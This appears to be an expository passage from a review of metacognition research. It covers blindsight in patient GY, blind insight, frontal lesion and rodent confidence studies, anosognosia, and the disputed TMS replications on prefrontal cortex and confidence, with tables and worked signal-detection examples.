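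This can't be the whole explanation, because moving a cut-off should leave d' unchanged. In forced choice an observer compares two samples, which in theory makes her d' about 1.41 (the square root of 2) times as high as in a yes/no task. Azzopardi and Cowey tested this on GY in 1997. *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* (Michel and Lau, 2021) reports that the ratio held on his sighted side, but that for still displays on his blind side his forced-choice d' was higher than the theory predicts. The 1998 experiments confirmed this gap for still stripes at four contrast levels but found none for moving displays. *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys* (Yoshida and Isa, 2015) reports a similar gap in two monkeys with damage to the same brain area on one side.

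An unsteady cut-off might explain the gap. If the cut-off varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1, a true d' of 1 will measure as 0.71 in the yes/no task, while the forced-choice result stays the same. Azzopardi and Cowey later proposed this themselves, and Ko and Lau simulated how it could happen. In their simulation, a simple rule for learning the best cut-off never stabilized after a sudden, large loss of sensitivity, but did after a gradual one. Their account therefore predicts a smaller gap between the two tasks in people who lose their sight slowly. Phillips finds the idea useful but says the learning rule needs more justification. He also suspects that the results depend heavily on how the simulation handles cases where the cut-off becomes infinite or undefined.

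### Weak sight or unconscious sight

Ko and Lau's account leaves open whether GY has any visual experience of the lights he denies seeing. Phillips argues that he does, and that blindsight is conscious vision so weak and strange that patients are reluctant to call it seeing.

If so, patients should report more awareness when the question changes. In one experiment, GY was told to press a button whenever he saw a bright white patch, and he hardly ever pressed it for patches in his blind field. When told to press if he was "aware of something", he responded across large parts of that field. Another patient, SL, first labelled her experiences "seen" or "guessed", and later used a four-point scale. Some of what she had called guessing turned out to include weak experiences, and when she reported no experience at all, she did no better than chance.

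Phillips's view also predicts that, for a fixed cut-off, reports of awareness will rise and fall with accuracy, because both depend on the same signal. Most blocks of 50 trials in a study of how well GY judged the direction of movement fitted this pattern: he either reported no awareness and performed at chance, or reported awareness and did better. In fewer blocks, he reported no awareness but still beat chance. Phillips suggests that GY sometimes got bored or gave the answers he thought the experimenters expected. GY has thought of himself as blind on one side since childhood, reads the papers about himself and flies around the world to take part in studies.

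Michel and Lau accept that patients are aware of some things, especially fast, high-contrast movement. They base their case on faint displays that are still or slow. They argue that awareness can explain a correct guess only if it has the right content. For example, a patient can't work out which way stripes were tilted just from sensing that something happened. They also point out that SL performed at chance on four of the five tasks while reporting awareness more than half the time, so her awareness can't have been a reliable guide to what she was looking at.

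Their main evidence comes from a 2011 experiment by Persaud and colleagues, who made the displays on GY's sighted side weaker until he was equally accurate on both sides. He reported awareness on 43 per cent of trials on his sighted side and 3 per cent on his blind side. Boredom or general caution should have affected his reports on both sides.

Phillips replies that equal scores don't imply similar experiences. A colour-blind driver can tell that a traffic light means stop from the position of the lit lamp, and does as well as someone who sees red. If the two sides of GY's visual field look different to him, he may require stronger evidence on one side before he says yes. Michel and Lau find this unlikely, since healthy people have trouble keeping different cut-offs for different parts of a display.

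Much of the dispute is about what a cut-off is. Phillips treats it as a standard for answering, so on his view GY has the experience but judges it too weak to report. Michel and Lau think there may also be a cut-off in perception itself, below which a signal produces no experience. They point to illusions in which a sound changes how many flashes people see. Such illusions can appear in the data as a change of cut-off, even though the perception itself changes. If an injury weakens the signal and the perceptual cut-off stays the same, patients will be correct when they say they saw nothing. Encouraging them to say yes more often would then change their answers but not what they see.

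Signal detection theory can't separate these two kinds of cut-off, because both produce the same pattern of yes and no answers. Phillips prefers his account partly because it needs only one of them. In *Blindsight Is Unconscious Perception*, Brogaard and Gatzia (2023) object that forced choice removes the effect of cautious answering. It does, but that only shows that the patients' good guesses are real, which Phillips accepts. The patients' denials still depend on a cut-off.

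The still displays are harder for him to explain. He suggests that GY's cut-off wanders because GY hardly uses his blind side in daily life, and so has little practice to steady it. Michel and Lau ask why the cut-off doesn't also wander with movement. GY might use movement on that side more, but they know of no evidence that he does. They think GY normally says yes when he sees something, and that without an experience to go by he has to keep working out where to put his cut-off.

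GY may also be unusual. Phillips cites a study of three other patients with similar damage, none of whom showed good performance without awareness. Two nearly always reported seeing with confidence, and their cut-offs were only 0.3 and 0.4 above neutral. There is good evidence that people can deny seeing things they can identify, but it doesn't settle whether they experience those things.

### Knowing when a guess is wrong

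It is fairly easy to imagine someone doing a task well but failing to monitor their performance. Scott, Dienes and colleagues (2014) reported the opposite in *Blind Insight*, where people answered no better than chance but were still more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

The researchers pooled data from 450 students who had memorised letter strings and then judged whether 60 or 64 new strings followed the same hidden rules. The students also rated their confidence in each answer. Some of the people with the worst scores would have been merely unlucky, so the researchers selected people who scored at or below chance on the first three-quarters of the test and analysed only the last quarter.

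This left 33 people. Their d' on the remaining trials was −0.06, not significantly different from zero. They were right on about 50 per cent of the answers in which they had some confidence, and on 42 per cent of those they called pure guesses. The researchers put the confidence rates straight into the formula for d', a shortcut that Fleming and Lau advise against, and got 0.23. Meta-d' was also above zero, at 1.10 with a standard error of 0.43.

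This is hard for a first-order model to explain, because a signal with no information about the rules can't show whether an answer is right. A second-order model can explain it if the second signal is informative. For example, someone might choose based on a misleading resemblance between two strings, then feel uneasy because the string breaks a pattern she has partly learned. Scott and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, in which an implicit check for errors uses information that the original choice did not.

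Slips of the finger could have the same effect if people noticed pressing the wrong key and lowered their confidence. But then their confident answers should have been right at least 58 per cent of the time, as far above chance as their guesses were below it. When the researchers simulated observers with a single signal, an unsteady cut-off rarely hid enough real ability to produce a d' of zero, and unequal variability in the signals rarely produced the observed link with confidence.

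The result is still fragile. It rests on 33 people with 15 or 16 trials each, and the main test gave a p-value of 0.028. The researchers first tried selecting people on half of the trials, but those people did better than chance on the rest, so they switched to three-quarters. The pattern of scores is also odd. If people are right exactly half the time overall and their guesses are worse than chance, their confident answers must be better than chance. Here the confident answers were only at chance, which suggests that the group as a whole was slightly below it. *Working Memory and Consciousness* describes related evidence from a study in which people detected their errors more often than chance even when the displays were too weak for them to see consciously. But blind insight still needs a larger experiment designed to look for it.

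### What GY knew about his own guesses

In *Post-decision wagering measures metacognitive content, not sensory consciousness* (2008), Anil Seth objected that the bets in these experiments measure what people know about their decisions rather than what they consciously see. This is why the bets are useful for studying self-monitoring.

GY also placed bets in the 2011 experiment, where his accuracy was the same on both sides. Michel and Lau report that he bet high just as often on his blind side as on his sighted side, so his overall confidence was similar and he seems to have known that his blind-side guesses were generally good. But his bets on the blind side were less closely related to whether he was right, which means his metacognitive sensitivity was lower there.

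Phillips points out that the experiment's measure mixes sensitivity with bias, but GY made as many high bets on his blind side as on his sighted side, which answers much of this objection. Phillips also points out that GY could have done best by always betting high, so he had little financial reason to show which answers he doubted. GY's bets on the blind side also seem to have tracked his accuracy better than chance, so his self-monitoring there was worse but not absent.

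This dissociation holds whoever is right about consciousness, but the explanations differ on what goes wrong. If Phillips is right, GY has a weak signal he could use but sets too high a standard for reporting it. If Michel and Lau are right, much of what guides his guesses never reaches the signal he would need to monitor them. Either way, his saying "no" is poor evidence that his brain registered nothing, and the same caution applies when a language model's output denies a change that its activations register. GY's injury also damaged his vision, so the researchers had to weaken the displays on his good side to make a fair comparison. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying people with frontal lesions whose eyesight is intact.

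Another experiment suggests that the fault can affect what GY does as well as what he says. Persaud and Cowey showed him stripes in the upper or lower part of his blind field and asked him to name the part where they did not appear. When the stripes had high contrast, he wrongly named the part they were in 62 per cent of the time, almost as often as when he was asked to find them (64 per cent). On his sighted side, he followed both instructions better as the contrast rose. Phillips thinks GY gave the answer he would normally give for where the stripes were, and switched to the other part only when he was sure he had seen them. His visual system had enough information to locate the stripes, but he could not use it to name the opposite part.

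## Damage to the front of the brain

Unlike GY, people with damage further forward in the brain can often still see and remember well enough to be compared fairly with healthy people. Researchers are especially interested in the anterior prefrontal cortex, which lies just behind the forehead. Healthy people with more grey matter there tend to judge their own answers on visual tasks more accurately, but only an injury or an intervention can show whether self-monitoring depends on that region.

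### Judging dots and judging words

Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014), in *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*, tested seven patients who had lost part of the anterior prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, in operations for tumours or epilepsy. They compared them with 19 healthy people and with 11 patients who had undergone similar operations on the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain. The temporal lobe group allowed them to check whether brain surgery in general upset people's confidence. All the patients had at least six months to recover before testing.

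In the visual task, people saw two circles of dots for 0.7 seconds and chose the one with more dots. One circle always held 50 dots. The computer adjusted the other so that the difference shrank by one dot after two correct answers in a row and grew by one dot after each error. Someone who found the task hard would get easier displays and score about the same as everyone else.

In the memory task, people studied 50 words for 30 to 90 seconds, then saw pairs of words and picked the one they had studied. The researchers did not adjust this task to each person, but the groups' scores did not differ significantly. Each task had 200 trials, and people rated their confidence from 1 to 6 after every choice.

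| | Frontal patients | Temporal patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on dots | 65.9% | 65.6% | 64.6% |
| Average difference in dots | 3.7 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Average confidence on dots | 3.91 | 3.83 | 4.15 |
| meta-d'/d' for dots | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| meta-d'/d' for words | 1.04 | 0.92 | 1.09 |

The frontal patients did the dot task as well as the other groups and were about as confident overall, but their confidence was a much poorer guide to which answers were right. Their average meta-d'/d', the measure of metacognitive efficiency, had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.28 to 0.64, compared with 0.75 to 1.02 for the healthy group. On the word task, their interval was 0.78 to 1.29, with no sign of a loss. The gap between frontal patients and healthy people differed between the two tasks (p = 0.010). The frontal patients had a lower average IQ than the healthy group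 (96 compared with 112), but adjusting for IQ, sex and lesion size made little difference.

This is good evidence that self-monitoring can get worse while performance stays the same, and that this can happen in just one kind of task. A high self-monitoring score on one task therefore doesn't guarantee a high score on another, even though the two scores are usually correlated in healthy people.

The second-order model would explain the loss as extra noise in the signal that evaluates the answer. Fleming and colleagues also suggest that the frontal area may help people keep a steady standard for what counts as "confident". A patient whose standard drifts from trial to trial could have normal average confidence, but a rating of 5 would mean different things on different trials. As with GY's possibly unsteady cut-off, this could happen even if the evidence was intact.

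### What seven patients cannot show

The lesions differed from patient to patient and often spread into neighbouring areas and the white matter that connects them, so the study can't show which part of the frontal lobe matters, or whether the lost connections did more harm than the lost cortex. The comparison with the temporal patients was also only borderline significant (p = 0.059 on one test and 0.044 on another).

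The scores are somewhat unreliable. An accuracy of 66 per cent corresponds to a d' of about 0.8, which is below the minimum of 1 that Rahnev recommends for this ratio. The researchers also left out one healthy volunteer whose meta-d' for dots was negative, because they could not take the logarithm of a negative ratio. Including that score would have lowered the healthy average and narrowed the gap a little.

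The finding about words is harder to interpret than the finding about dots. Dots may be harder to monitor than words, so a mild general loss would show up there first. The healthy group's efficiency was also lower for dots. Fleming and colleagues think this explanation is unlikely, since both tasks involved a choice between two options followed by the same rating, but they acknowledge that ruling it out would require patients with the opposite pattern. They cite one study in which damage to the parietal lobe, towards the back of the brain, altered people's confidence in their memories without making the memories worse. The patients in Fleming's study may also have had trouble monitoring their memory straight after surgery and recovered by the time of the test, on average about two years later.

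Work on monkeys makes it unlikely that the frontal lobe monitors only what an animal sees. *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex* (Kwok, Cai and Buckley, 2019) reports that macaques needed an upper region on the side of the prefrontal cortex to judge their own memories, but not the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eyes. The patients may have kept the ability to monitor their memory because surgeons left the relevant parts of the frontal lobe in place.

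By contrast, Lemaitre, Herbet and colleagues (2018) report in *Preserved metacognitive ability despite unilateral or bilateral anterior prefrontal resection* that seven patients kept their self-monitoring ability after surgeons removed anterior prefrontal tissue from one or both sides of the brain. Science Trends' *Observing Mental Abilities In Patients After A Unilateral Or Bilateral Anterior Prefrontal Resection* attributes this to the many overlapping networks that support such abilities, which can make up for a lost area. If so, losing the area can impair self-monitoring but does not always do so, and seven patients are too few to show how often it does.

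### Frontal damage and what people say they see

Frontal damage may also change whether people say they saw something. In *Causal role of prefrontal cortex in the threshold for access to consciousness* (2009), Del Cul, Dehaene and colleagues tested patients with frontal lesions using backward masking, in which a second image follows a brief first one and makes it harder to see. They measured how well patients could identify the first image and whether patients said they had seen it. They also used cues to direct attention, in case the patients were just less attentive.

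The patients needed easier conditions than healthy people before they reported seeing the image, especially if their damage was in the left anterior prefrontal cortex. Their ability to identify the image was less impaired. When they did report seeing it, they identified it about as well as healthy people. Del Cul and colleagues proposed that identifying an image and reporting it depend on partly separate routes.

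The frontal patients in the dot study, whose lesions were mostly on the right, had normal confidence on average, but it tracked their accuracy poorly. Del Cul's patients reported seeing less overall. This looks more like a change of threshold, though weaker vision may also have contributed, since they were somewhat worse at identifying the images.

Researchers disagree about whether such results bear on conscious experience. Michel, in *Conscious Perception and the Prefrontal Cortex*, calls the two sides prefrontalists, who think visual experience requires the prefrontal cortex, and localists, who think activity in the visual areas is enough. The localists' simplest argument is that people with frontal damage can generally still see. *The Neural Correlates of Consciousness and Attention* cites many clinical cases of frontal damage without impaired consciousness, including some that followed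 surgery on both sides of the brain.

Odegaard, Knight and Lau replied in *Should a Few Null Findings Falsify Prefrontal Theories of Conscious Perception?* (2017) that frontal damage does change subjective perception, and that studies finding no change often used methods too insensitive to detect it. They also accused critics of confusing the experience of seeing with the ability to do visual tasks. For example, a patient may read every letter on an eye chart, but the test doesn't measure how clearly she experiences them.

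A recent stroke study found an effect that an eye chart would miss. Some pictures can be seen in two ways, and people looking at them switch back and forth between the two. In *Ischemic lesions to the inferior frontal cortex slow perceptual switching*, eight patients whose strokes had damaged a lower part of the frontal lobe switched less often than 13 whose strokes had spared it. The paper presents its results as preliminary because the groups were small and their lesions varied.

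Healthy tissue on the other side of the brain could also hide the effect of an injury. *A little history goes a long way* describes an experiment by Nakamura and Mishkin, who removed frontal and parietal tissue from one side of monkeys' brains and disconnected the remaining frontal and parietal areas from the visual cortex. The monkeys behaved as if they were blind, although they still had a visual cortex. But the experiment also disabled parietal areas, so it doesn't show what the frontal lobe does alone. Michel thinks that the prefrontalists are more likely to be right but that the debate is far from settled.

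Evidence that patients with frontal damage can see does not count against a frontal role in self-monitoring. The patients in the dot study could see the dots well, and their problem appeared only when the researchers compared their confidence with their accuracy. The findings of Lemaitre and colleagues challenge a frontal role more seriously because they concern self-monitoring itself.

### Rats waiting for water

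Surgical lesions are permanent and rarely confined to one area. In animals, researchers can switch off a small region for a few hours and test the same animal with and without it. They can also see whether the animal acts on its confidence.

In *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014) trained thirsty rats to sniff a mixture of two odours and go left or right depending on which was stronger. If a rat chose correctly, water usually arrived after a delay of half a second to eight seconds. If it chose wrongly, nothing happened, and the rat had to decide when to give up and start another trial. The researchers also withheld the water on 10 to 15 per cent of correct trials to measure how long the rats would wait when they were right.

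A rat that is probably right should wait longer. As time passes without water, an error becomes more likely, and at some point starting again is the better bet. Lak and colleagues worked out the best waiting time as

waiting time = τ × ln[ C/(1 − C) × (1 − kτ)/(kτ) ].

C is the rat's confidence, τ describes how spread out the delays are (1.5 seconds here), and k is the average number of rewards per second. Suppose a rat earns a reward every 7.5 seconds on average, so that kτ is 0.2. It should wait about 2.7 seconds with a confidence of 0.6 and about 5.4 seconds with a confidence of 0.9. Below 0.2, it should leave at once.

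The rats' behaviour fitted the model well. Their accuracy rose from chance on trials with the shortest waits to nearly perfect on trials with the longest. The easier the trial, the longer they waited if they were right and the less they waited if they were wrong. Fleming and Daw showed that a first-order model predicts this pattern too, so the pattern doesn't show that rats have a separate evaluator.

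The researchers then used muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, to switch off the orbitofrontal cortex of four rats on some days. The rats chose between the odours as accurately as before and waited about as long on average. But they waited less after correct choices and longer after errors, so their waiting times distinguished the two less well. If the drug had merely made them impatient or less interested in water, they should have waited less after both.

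The researchers had operated on nine rats, but the tubes for the drug were misplaced in five of them. In two, the tubes also reached an area that processes smell, and the drug made the rats' choices less accurate. In the other three, the tubes missed the orbitofrontal region, and the drug affected neither their choices nor their waiting. These results are some evidence that the location mattered, although the main result comes from four rats.

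The rats' waiting was both their report of confidence and the behaviour that depended on it, so the drug may have damaged the confidence signal or only stopped the rats from using it to decide how long to wait. Lak and colleagues think the brain probably computes choice and confidence together elsewhere and passes the result to the orbitofrontal cortex. Recordings from monkeys fit this idea. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision in the parietal cortex*, found that neurons involved in building up the evidence for a choice also carry information about whether the choice is correct. Confidence and choice could therefore start from the same evidence, and damage could still disrupt confidence without affecting choice if it blocks a path that only confidence uses.

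It is also unclear how specialised the orbitofrontal cortex is. *Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex* (Masset, Ott and colleagues) describes a confidence signal there that is not tied to one sense or one kind of behaviour. The frontal patients' loss, by contrast, affected dots but not words. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to context-dependent timing under ambiguity*, Marmur, Rajabi and colleagues (2026) had mice respond to sounds that predicted a reward more reliably at some times than at others. Mice normally waited longer when the sounds were less reliable, but this effect was weaker when the researchers switched off the orbitofrontal cortex. The area may help animals adjust their timing to uncertainty in general, including uncertainty about their own choices.

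### Monkeys that opt out

In *Responses of pulvinar neurons reflect a subject's confidence in visual categorization*, Komura and colleagues (2013) studied the pulvinar, a visual part of the thalamus, deep in the brain. Monkeys sorted visual displays into categories but could opt out of a trial for a smaller, guaranteed reward. When the researchers switched off the pulvinar, the monkeys opted out more often but sorted the displays as accurately as before.

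The monkeys may have become less confident without becoming less able, but Lak and colleagues point out that they may instead have become less willing to take risks, or less attentive. An opt-out also replaces the answer, so researchers can't check whether the monkey would have been wrong on that trial. The rats gave both an answer and a waiting time, so the researchers could compare the two. Opting out more often could just be a change in metacognitive bias, while the rats' waiting times show a loss of metacognitive sensitivity.

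### Denying a disability

Some patients are unaware of a much more obvious problem. After a stroke, a person whose left arm is completely paralysed may insist that she can lift it, even after she has tried and failed. Neurologists call this anosognosia, a lack of awareness of one's own illness or disability.

Anosognosia is a false belief about an ability. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well someone can tell their successes from their failures, so its measures, AUROC and meta-d', can't be calculated for a patient who fails every time she tries to lift her arm. Her confidence is far too high, which looks like an extreme metacognitive bias, but most overconfident people would change their minds after seeing that their arm hadn't moved.

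The difference is easier to see with memory, where patients usually get some things right. A patient might insist that her memory is excellent when she is doing little better than guessing, yet still be more confident in every correct answer than in any error, like Fleming and Lau's overconfident quiz-taker. The frontal patients in the dot study had the reverse problem. Their overall confidence was normal, but they could not tell very well which answers to doubt.

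*Thinking about thinking*, a review of brain-imaging studies, notes that patients with Alzheimer's disease can have trouble monitoring their memory independently of how bad their memory is. Some studies have found that their insight is worse than their performance would suggest, and others that it is better.

A brief loss of awareness can also occur during surgery. Ng, Herbet and colleagues studied patients who were awake while surgeons applied electric current to their brains. In some cases, the current disrupted a task and the patient failed to remember or criticise the mistake. Most of the sites where this happened lay along pathways involved in processing meaning, and the researchers suspect that the current had temporarily disconnected a long bundle of fibres running from the front of the brain to the back. A patient who can't remember a mistake may still have noticed it at the time,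 so these cases could involve memory as well as self-monitoring.

Fleming and colleagues cite evidence that patients who are less aware of their problems engage less with rehabilitation and are less likely to take their medication as prescribed. The evidence comes from conditions including brain injury, Alzheimer's disease, schizophrenia and addiction.

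## Brain stimulation and the dispute over replication

Researchers can compare a patient with brain damage only with other people, often long after the injury, when the brain has had time to adapt. With brain stimulation, they can disturb one area of a healthy person's brain for a moment or a few minutes and compare that person's performance with and without the disturbance.

These studies usually use transcranial magnetic stimulation, or TMS. A researcher holds a coil against the head and sends a brief pulse of current through it. The pulse creates a magnetic field that passes through the skull and causes small electric currents in the tissue underneath, disrupting neural activity there. Since the researcher chooses when and where to stimulate, TMS can show that an area affects self-monitoring.

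TMS is also noisy, and over the forehead it can make the face twitch. These distractions alone could disturb people's judgments. Researchers can avoid this by stimulating before the task instead of during it. In theta-burst stimulation, the coil delivers bursts of three rapid pulses, five times a second. Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017) explain in *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex* that 40 seconds of this over the motor cortex makes it less excitable for about 20 minutes, which leaves time for a test without the distractions.

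### The original result and two attempts to repeat it

In 2010 Rounis and colleagues applied theta-burst stimulation to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area on the upper side of the frontal lobe. Twenty people saw a square and a diamond flash for 33 milliseconds on opposite sides of the screen, and said which was on which side. They also said whether the shapes looked clear or unclear compared with the other displays in the experiment. The computer adjusted the contrast to keep everyone at about 75 per cent correct. Each person did the task before and after real stimulation, and before and after a sham version.

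Rounis and colleagues scored self-monitoring by subtracting d' from meta-d'. The change in this score was about 0.4 lower with real stimulation than with sham stimulation. People told the shapes apart as well as before, but their ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

People can easily tell real stimulation from a sham, though, and may behave as they think the researchers expect. Bor and colleagues therefore gave their control group real stimulation on the top of the head, where they expected it to have no effect. They also asked people whether they were guessing or had at least some confidence, instead of how clear the shapes looked. Finally, they fixed a bug that sometimes made the contrast jump erratically.

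Their first experiment had 90 people in five groups that received stimulation in different places. They excluded anyone with a hit rate or false-alarm rate below 5 or above 95 per cent, either for the shapes or for the confidence ratings. After these and a few other exclusions, 53 people remained, including 12 in the dorsolateral group and 12 in the control group. The change in self-monitoring differed between these two groups by only 0.06, and in the opposite direction to the 2010 result (p = 0.41). The Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, was 0.46. This means the data were about twice as likely if stimulation had no effect as if it had an effect like the one in 2010, which is weak evidence either way.

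The second experiment had 27 people, or 17 after exclusions, who all received dorsolateral stimulation first. Their scores rose by 0.07 on average. Anyone whose score had changed by about 0.4 or more came back for a control session. Of the seven who did, three had got worse and four had got better. In the control session, six of the seven scores again changed by more than 0.4.

Bor and colleagues had hoped to find at least one person who got worse after dorsolateral stimulation but stayed the same after the control, and found none. But scores changed so much after the control stimulation, at the top of the head, that they are too noisy to show much about any one person. The averages are more informative. When Bor and colleagues combined the dorsolateral results from both experiments, the Bayes factor was 0.34, close to the usual threshold for substantial evidence of no effect.

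### The argument over extreme scores

Much of the dispute is about the participants Bor and colleagues excluded. Someone who completes 300 trials at 75 per cent correct makes 75 errors. If she is confident in four of those errors instead of one, the z-score of her rate of confident errors changes by 0.6. If she is confident in 40 instead of 37, it changes by only 0.1. A few careless key presses can therefore have a large effect on meta-d' when this rate is close to 0 or 1.

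When Bor and colleagues put these people back into the first experiment, the dorsolateral group did significantly worse than the control group (p = 0.037). Most of the difference came from the control group, whose scores rose by 0.45. The dorsolateral group's scores fell by 0.29. Bor and colleagues presented this as an example of how unstable scores can produce a false result.

Ruby, Maniscalco and Peters (2018), in *On a ‘failed’ attempt to manipulate visual metacognition*, saw it as a successful replication. Maniscalco had worked on the original study. They simulated 1,000 experiments like Bor's first in which stimulation impaired self-monitoring as much as in 2010, and 1,000 in which it had no effect. Excluding people with extreme scores barely changed the false positive rate, which was 4.6 per cent without exclusions and 4.8 per cent with them.

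They then looked for simulated experiments that matched Bor's pattern, with a significant result when everyone was included but not after exclusions. This happened in 8.9 per cent of the experiments with a real effect and 2.9 per cent of those without one. Someone who first thought a real effect was as likely as not should therefore think it 75 per cent likely after seeing this pattern.

This calculation includes an analysis that Bor and colleagues considered invalid. In the same simulations, the result after exclusions was not significant in 59 per cent of experiments with a real effect and 95 per cent of those without one. Someone who initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the effect was real, and looked only at that result, would lower their estimate to 38 per cent.

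Bor, Barrett and colleagues (2018) replied in *Response to Ruby et al* that they had excluded people because meta-d' no longer measured those people's self-monitoring, and that this reason held regardless of how the exclusions affected false positives. They also recalculated meta-d' in two other ways.

| Method of estimating meta-d' | p-value with extreme scores | p-value without them |
|---|---|---|
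| Least squares, as in 2010 | 0.037 | 0.41 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Bayesian model | 0.65 | 0.54 |

The effect appeared with only one method, and only when the extreme scores were included. Even then, it was significant only because Bor and colleagues used a one-tailed test, which checks for a change in one direction. The result is therefore hard to accept as a replication.

The original result has a similar weakness. Thirteen of the 20 people in the 2010 study had at least one extreme score. When Ruby and colleagues excluded them at Bor's request, the effect was no longer significant, though a sample of seven is too small to detect most real effects.

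Bor's experiments were also too small to settle the question. Ruby estimated that one had a 41 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one reported in 2010, and the other a 31 per cent chance. If that effect were real, both experiments would miss it about four times in ten. The original study had only a 31 per cent chance of detecting it, and studies that small tend to overestimate the effects they find.

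### A registered study and a test with faces

A larger study could have helped settle the matter. In February 2021, before the results were known, a journal accepted a plan to test 62 people, described in *Prefrontal-Parietal-cTBS Effects on Metacognitive Awareness* (Martin, Lane and Hsu, 2022). The researchers withdrew it in August 2022 with only 20 participants, because of COVID-19 and the end of their funding. They published their results as an ordinary article, *DLPFC-PPC-cTBS effects on metacognitive awareness* (2023).

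Martin and colleagues analysed 21 of the 33 people who finished the experiment, excluding the others mainly for low accuracy. In the square and diamond task, dorsolateral stimulation did not impair self-monitoring, and the data were about eight times as likely under no impairment as under an impairment. A second task used illusory squares and diamonds, which people see when shapes like Pac-Man mark the corners. The analysis of this task showed an impairment only after the researchers removed one outlier, and the Bayes factor of about 2 is weak evidence.

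The stimulation may have been too weak to have much effect. Martin and colleagues adjusted its strength for the distance between the scalp and the brain, so the dorsolateral area received pulses about half as strong as those given to the control area. Participants' self-monitoring was also poor to begin with, which left less room for it to get worse.

Stimulation may also have missed its target in the earlier studies. Rounis and Bor both found the dorsolateral area by measuring five centimetres forward from the spot where stimulation made the hand twitch, which can be a different place in different brains. Lapate, Samaha and colleagues (2020), in *Perceptual metacognition of human faces*, used a scan of each person's brain to guide the coil to the left side of the prefrontal cortex. They then showed faces for 17 milliseconds and asked people whether each face was upright or upside down, and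 how clearly they had seen it.

In 28 people, the AUROC of the ratings for faces just visible enough to judge was lower after frontal stimulation than after stimulation of an area involved in touch (p = 0.027). Meta-d' also fell (p = 0.046), while accuracy and average visibility did not change reliably. The drop in meta-d' relative to d' was not significant for these faces (p = 0.094). Across the full range of faces, this drop depended on contrast and was largest at medium contrasts.

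Stimulation had no such effect when people judged whether the faces were happy or fearful. That could mean the area helps monitor only some kinds of judgment, as the frontal patients' results for dots and words suggested. But the difference between the two face tasks was significant on only one of the three measures, so Lapate and colleagues advise caution about it.

### Pulses during each decision

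People who do a whole task after theta-burst stimulation have time to get used to feeling more or less sure, and may adjust their ratings to compensate. Shekhar and Rahnev tried to prevent this in a 2018 experiment by stimulating on every trial and changing the target area every 40 trials. People judged which way a patch of stripes tilted and rated their confidence from 1 to 4 (Shekhar, 2021, *Distinguishing the Role of Dorsolateral and Anterior PFC in Visual Metacognition*). The researchers delivered three pulses between 250 and 450 milliseconds after the stripes appeared, when they thought people would be working out how sure they were.

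In the 18 people they analysed, dorsolateral pulses lowered average confidence by 0.09 points compared with pulses to the touch area (p = 0.005). Accuracy did not change. The effect is small, and confidence after dorsolateral pulses was not significantly lower than after pulses to the anterior prefrontal cortex (p = 0.12).

Shekhar suggests that the dorsolateral area reads out the strength of the evidence behind a choice and passes it to the anterior area, which turns it into a confidence rating. If r is the evidence, its sign determines the choice and its absolute value, |r|, is its strength. In her model, dorsolateral pulses reduce the readout to |r| − Δ, where Δ is a small constant, which lowers confidence without changing the choice. The model reproduces the results, but Shekhar chose its settings after seeing them, so the fit is not independent evidence for the model.

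Pulses to the anterior area had no overall effect on metacognitive efficiency. However, efficiency rose by 0.22 from the first half of each block of trials to the second (p = 0.03), which did not happen with pulses to the other areas. In 2016, Rahnev and colleagues had also found better self-monitoring after theta-burst stimulation of this region. These results are hard to reconcile with the poor self-monitoring of Fleming's patients, who had lost tissue there. Shekhar suggests that the area normally adds information from outside the task, such as how alert a person feels. Disrupting it could then make ratings more accurate in a laboratory, but this doesn't explain why losing tissue there made the patients' self-monitoring worse.

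In 2023 Xue and colleagues stimulated the same dorsolateral site with single pulses and got the opposite result to Shekhar and Rahnev. Rahnev reports that confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same, for pulses delivered anywhere from 200 to 500 milliseconds after the stimulus. He explains the difference by assuming that single pulses excite the area and trains of three inhibit it. If so, researchers can raise or lower confidence by stimulating the same site. But they inferred the effect on the neurons from the type of pulse and did not measure it.

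Brain areas that prepare movements may also contribute to confidence. In *Action-Specific Disruption of Perceptual Confidence*, Fleming, Maniscalco and colleagues (2014) applied single pulses to the premotor cortex, which helps plan actions. People became less confident in their correct answers when the pulse stimulated the area for the response they had not chosen. This fits the second-order model, in which a person's own response is evidence about whether she is right.

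### More noise and more confidence

Disturbing the visual areas makes people less accurate but more confident. In *Direct injection of noise to the visual cortex decreases accuracy*, Rahnev, Maniscalco and colleagues (2011) asked people which way a small bar tilted and whether their confidence was high or low. A tenth of a second after the bar appeared, the researchers delivered a pulse to either the visual cortex or the top of the head. Strong pulses to the visual cortex can make people see flashes of light, so the researchers used weaker ones. They placed the bar where each person had seen flashes from the stronger pulses.

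Pulses to the visual cortex made people less accurate and more confident than pulses to the top of the head, though no one noticed any difference in how the bars looked. The analysis included only six of the 11 people tested, because four never saw flashes and one performed at chance. But in 2014 Fetsch and colleagues also found lower accuracy with higher confidence in monkeys when they passed weak currents through electrodes in brain areas that respond to movement.

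Both groups of researchers think the stimulation added noise to the visual signal while the observers kept their old standards for feeling sure, which would be a case of variance neglect. The observer in the earlier example has an internal signal that averages −1 for left and +1 for right, and reports high confidence when the signal is below −2 or above +2. Suppose stimulation raises the signal's standard deviation from 1 to 1.5 without changing the averages.

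| | Without stimulation | With stimulation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 84% | 75% |
| High confidence overall | 16% | 28% |
| High confidence when correct | 19% | 34% |
| High confidence when wrong | 1% | 9% |

The extra noise pushes the signal past zero more often, which causes errors, and past the cut-offs more often, which produces high confidence. This changes her bias, but her ratings still use all the evidence behind her choices, so meta-d' falls only as far as d' does and their ratio stays at 1.

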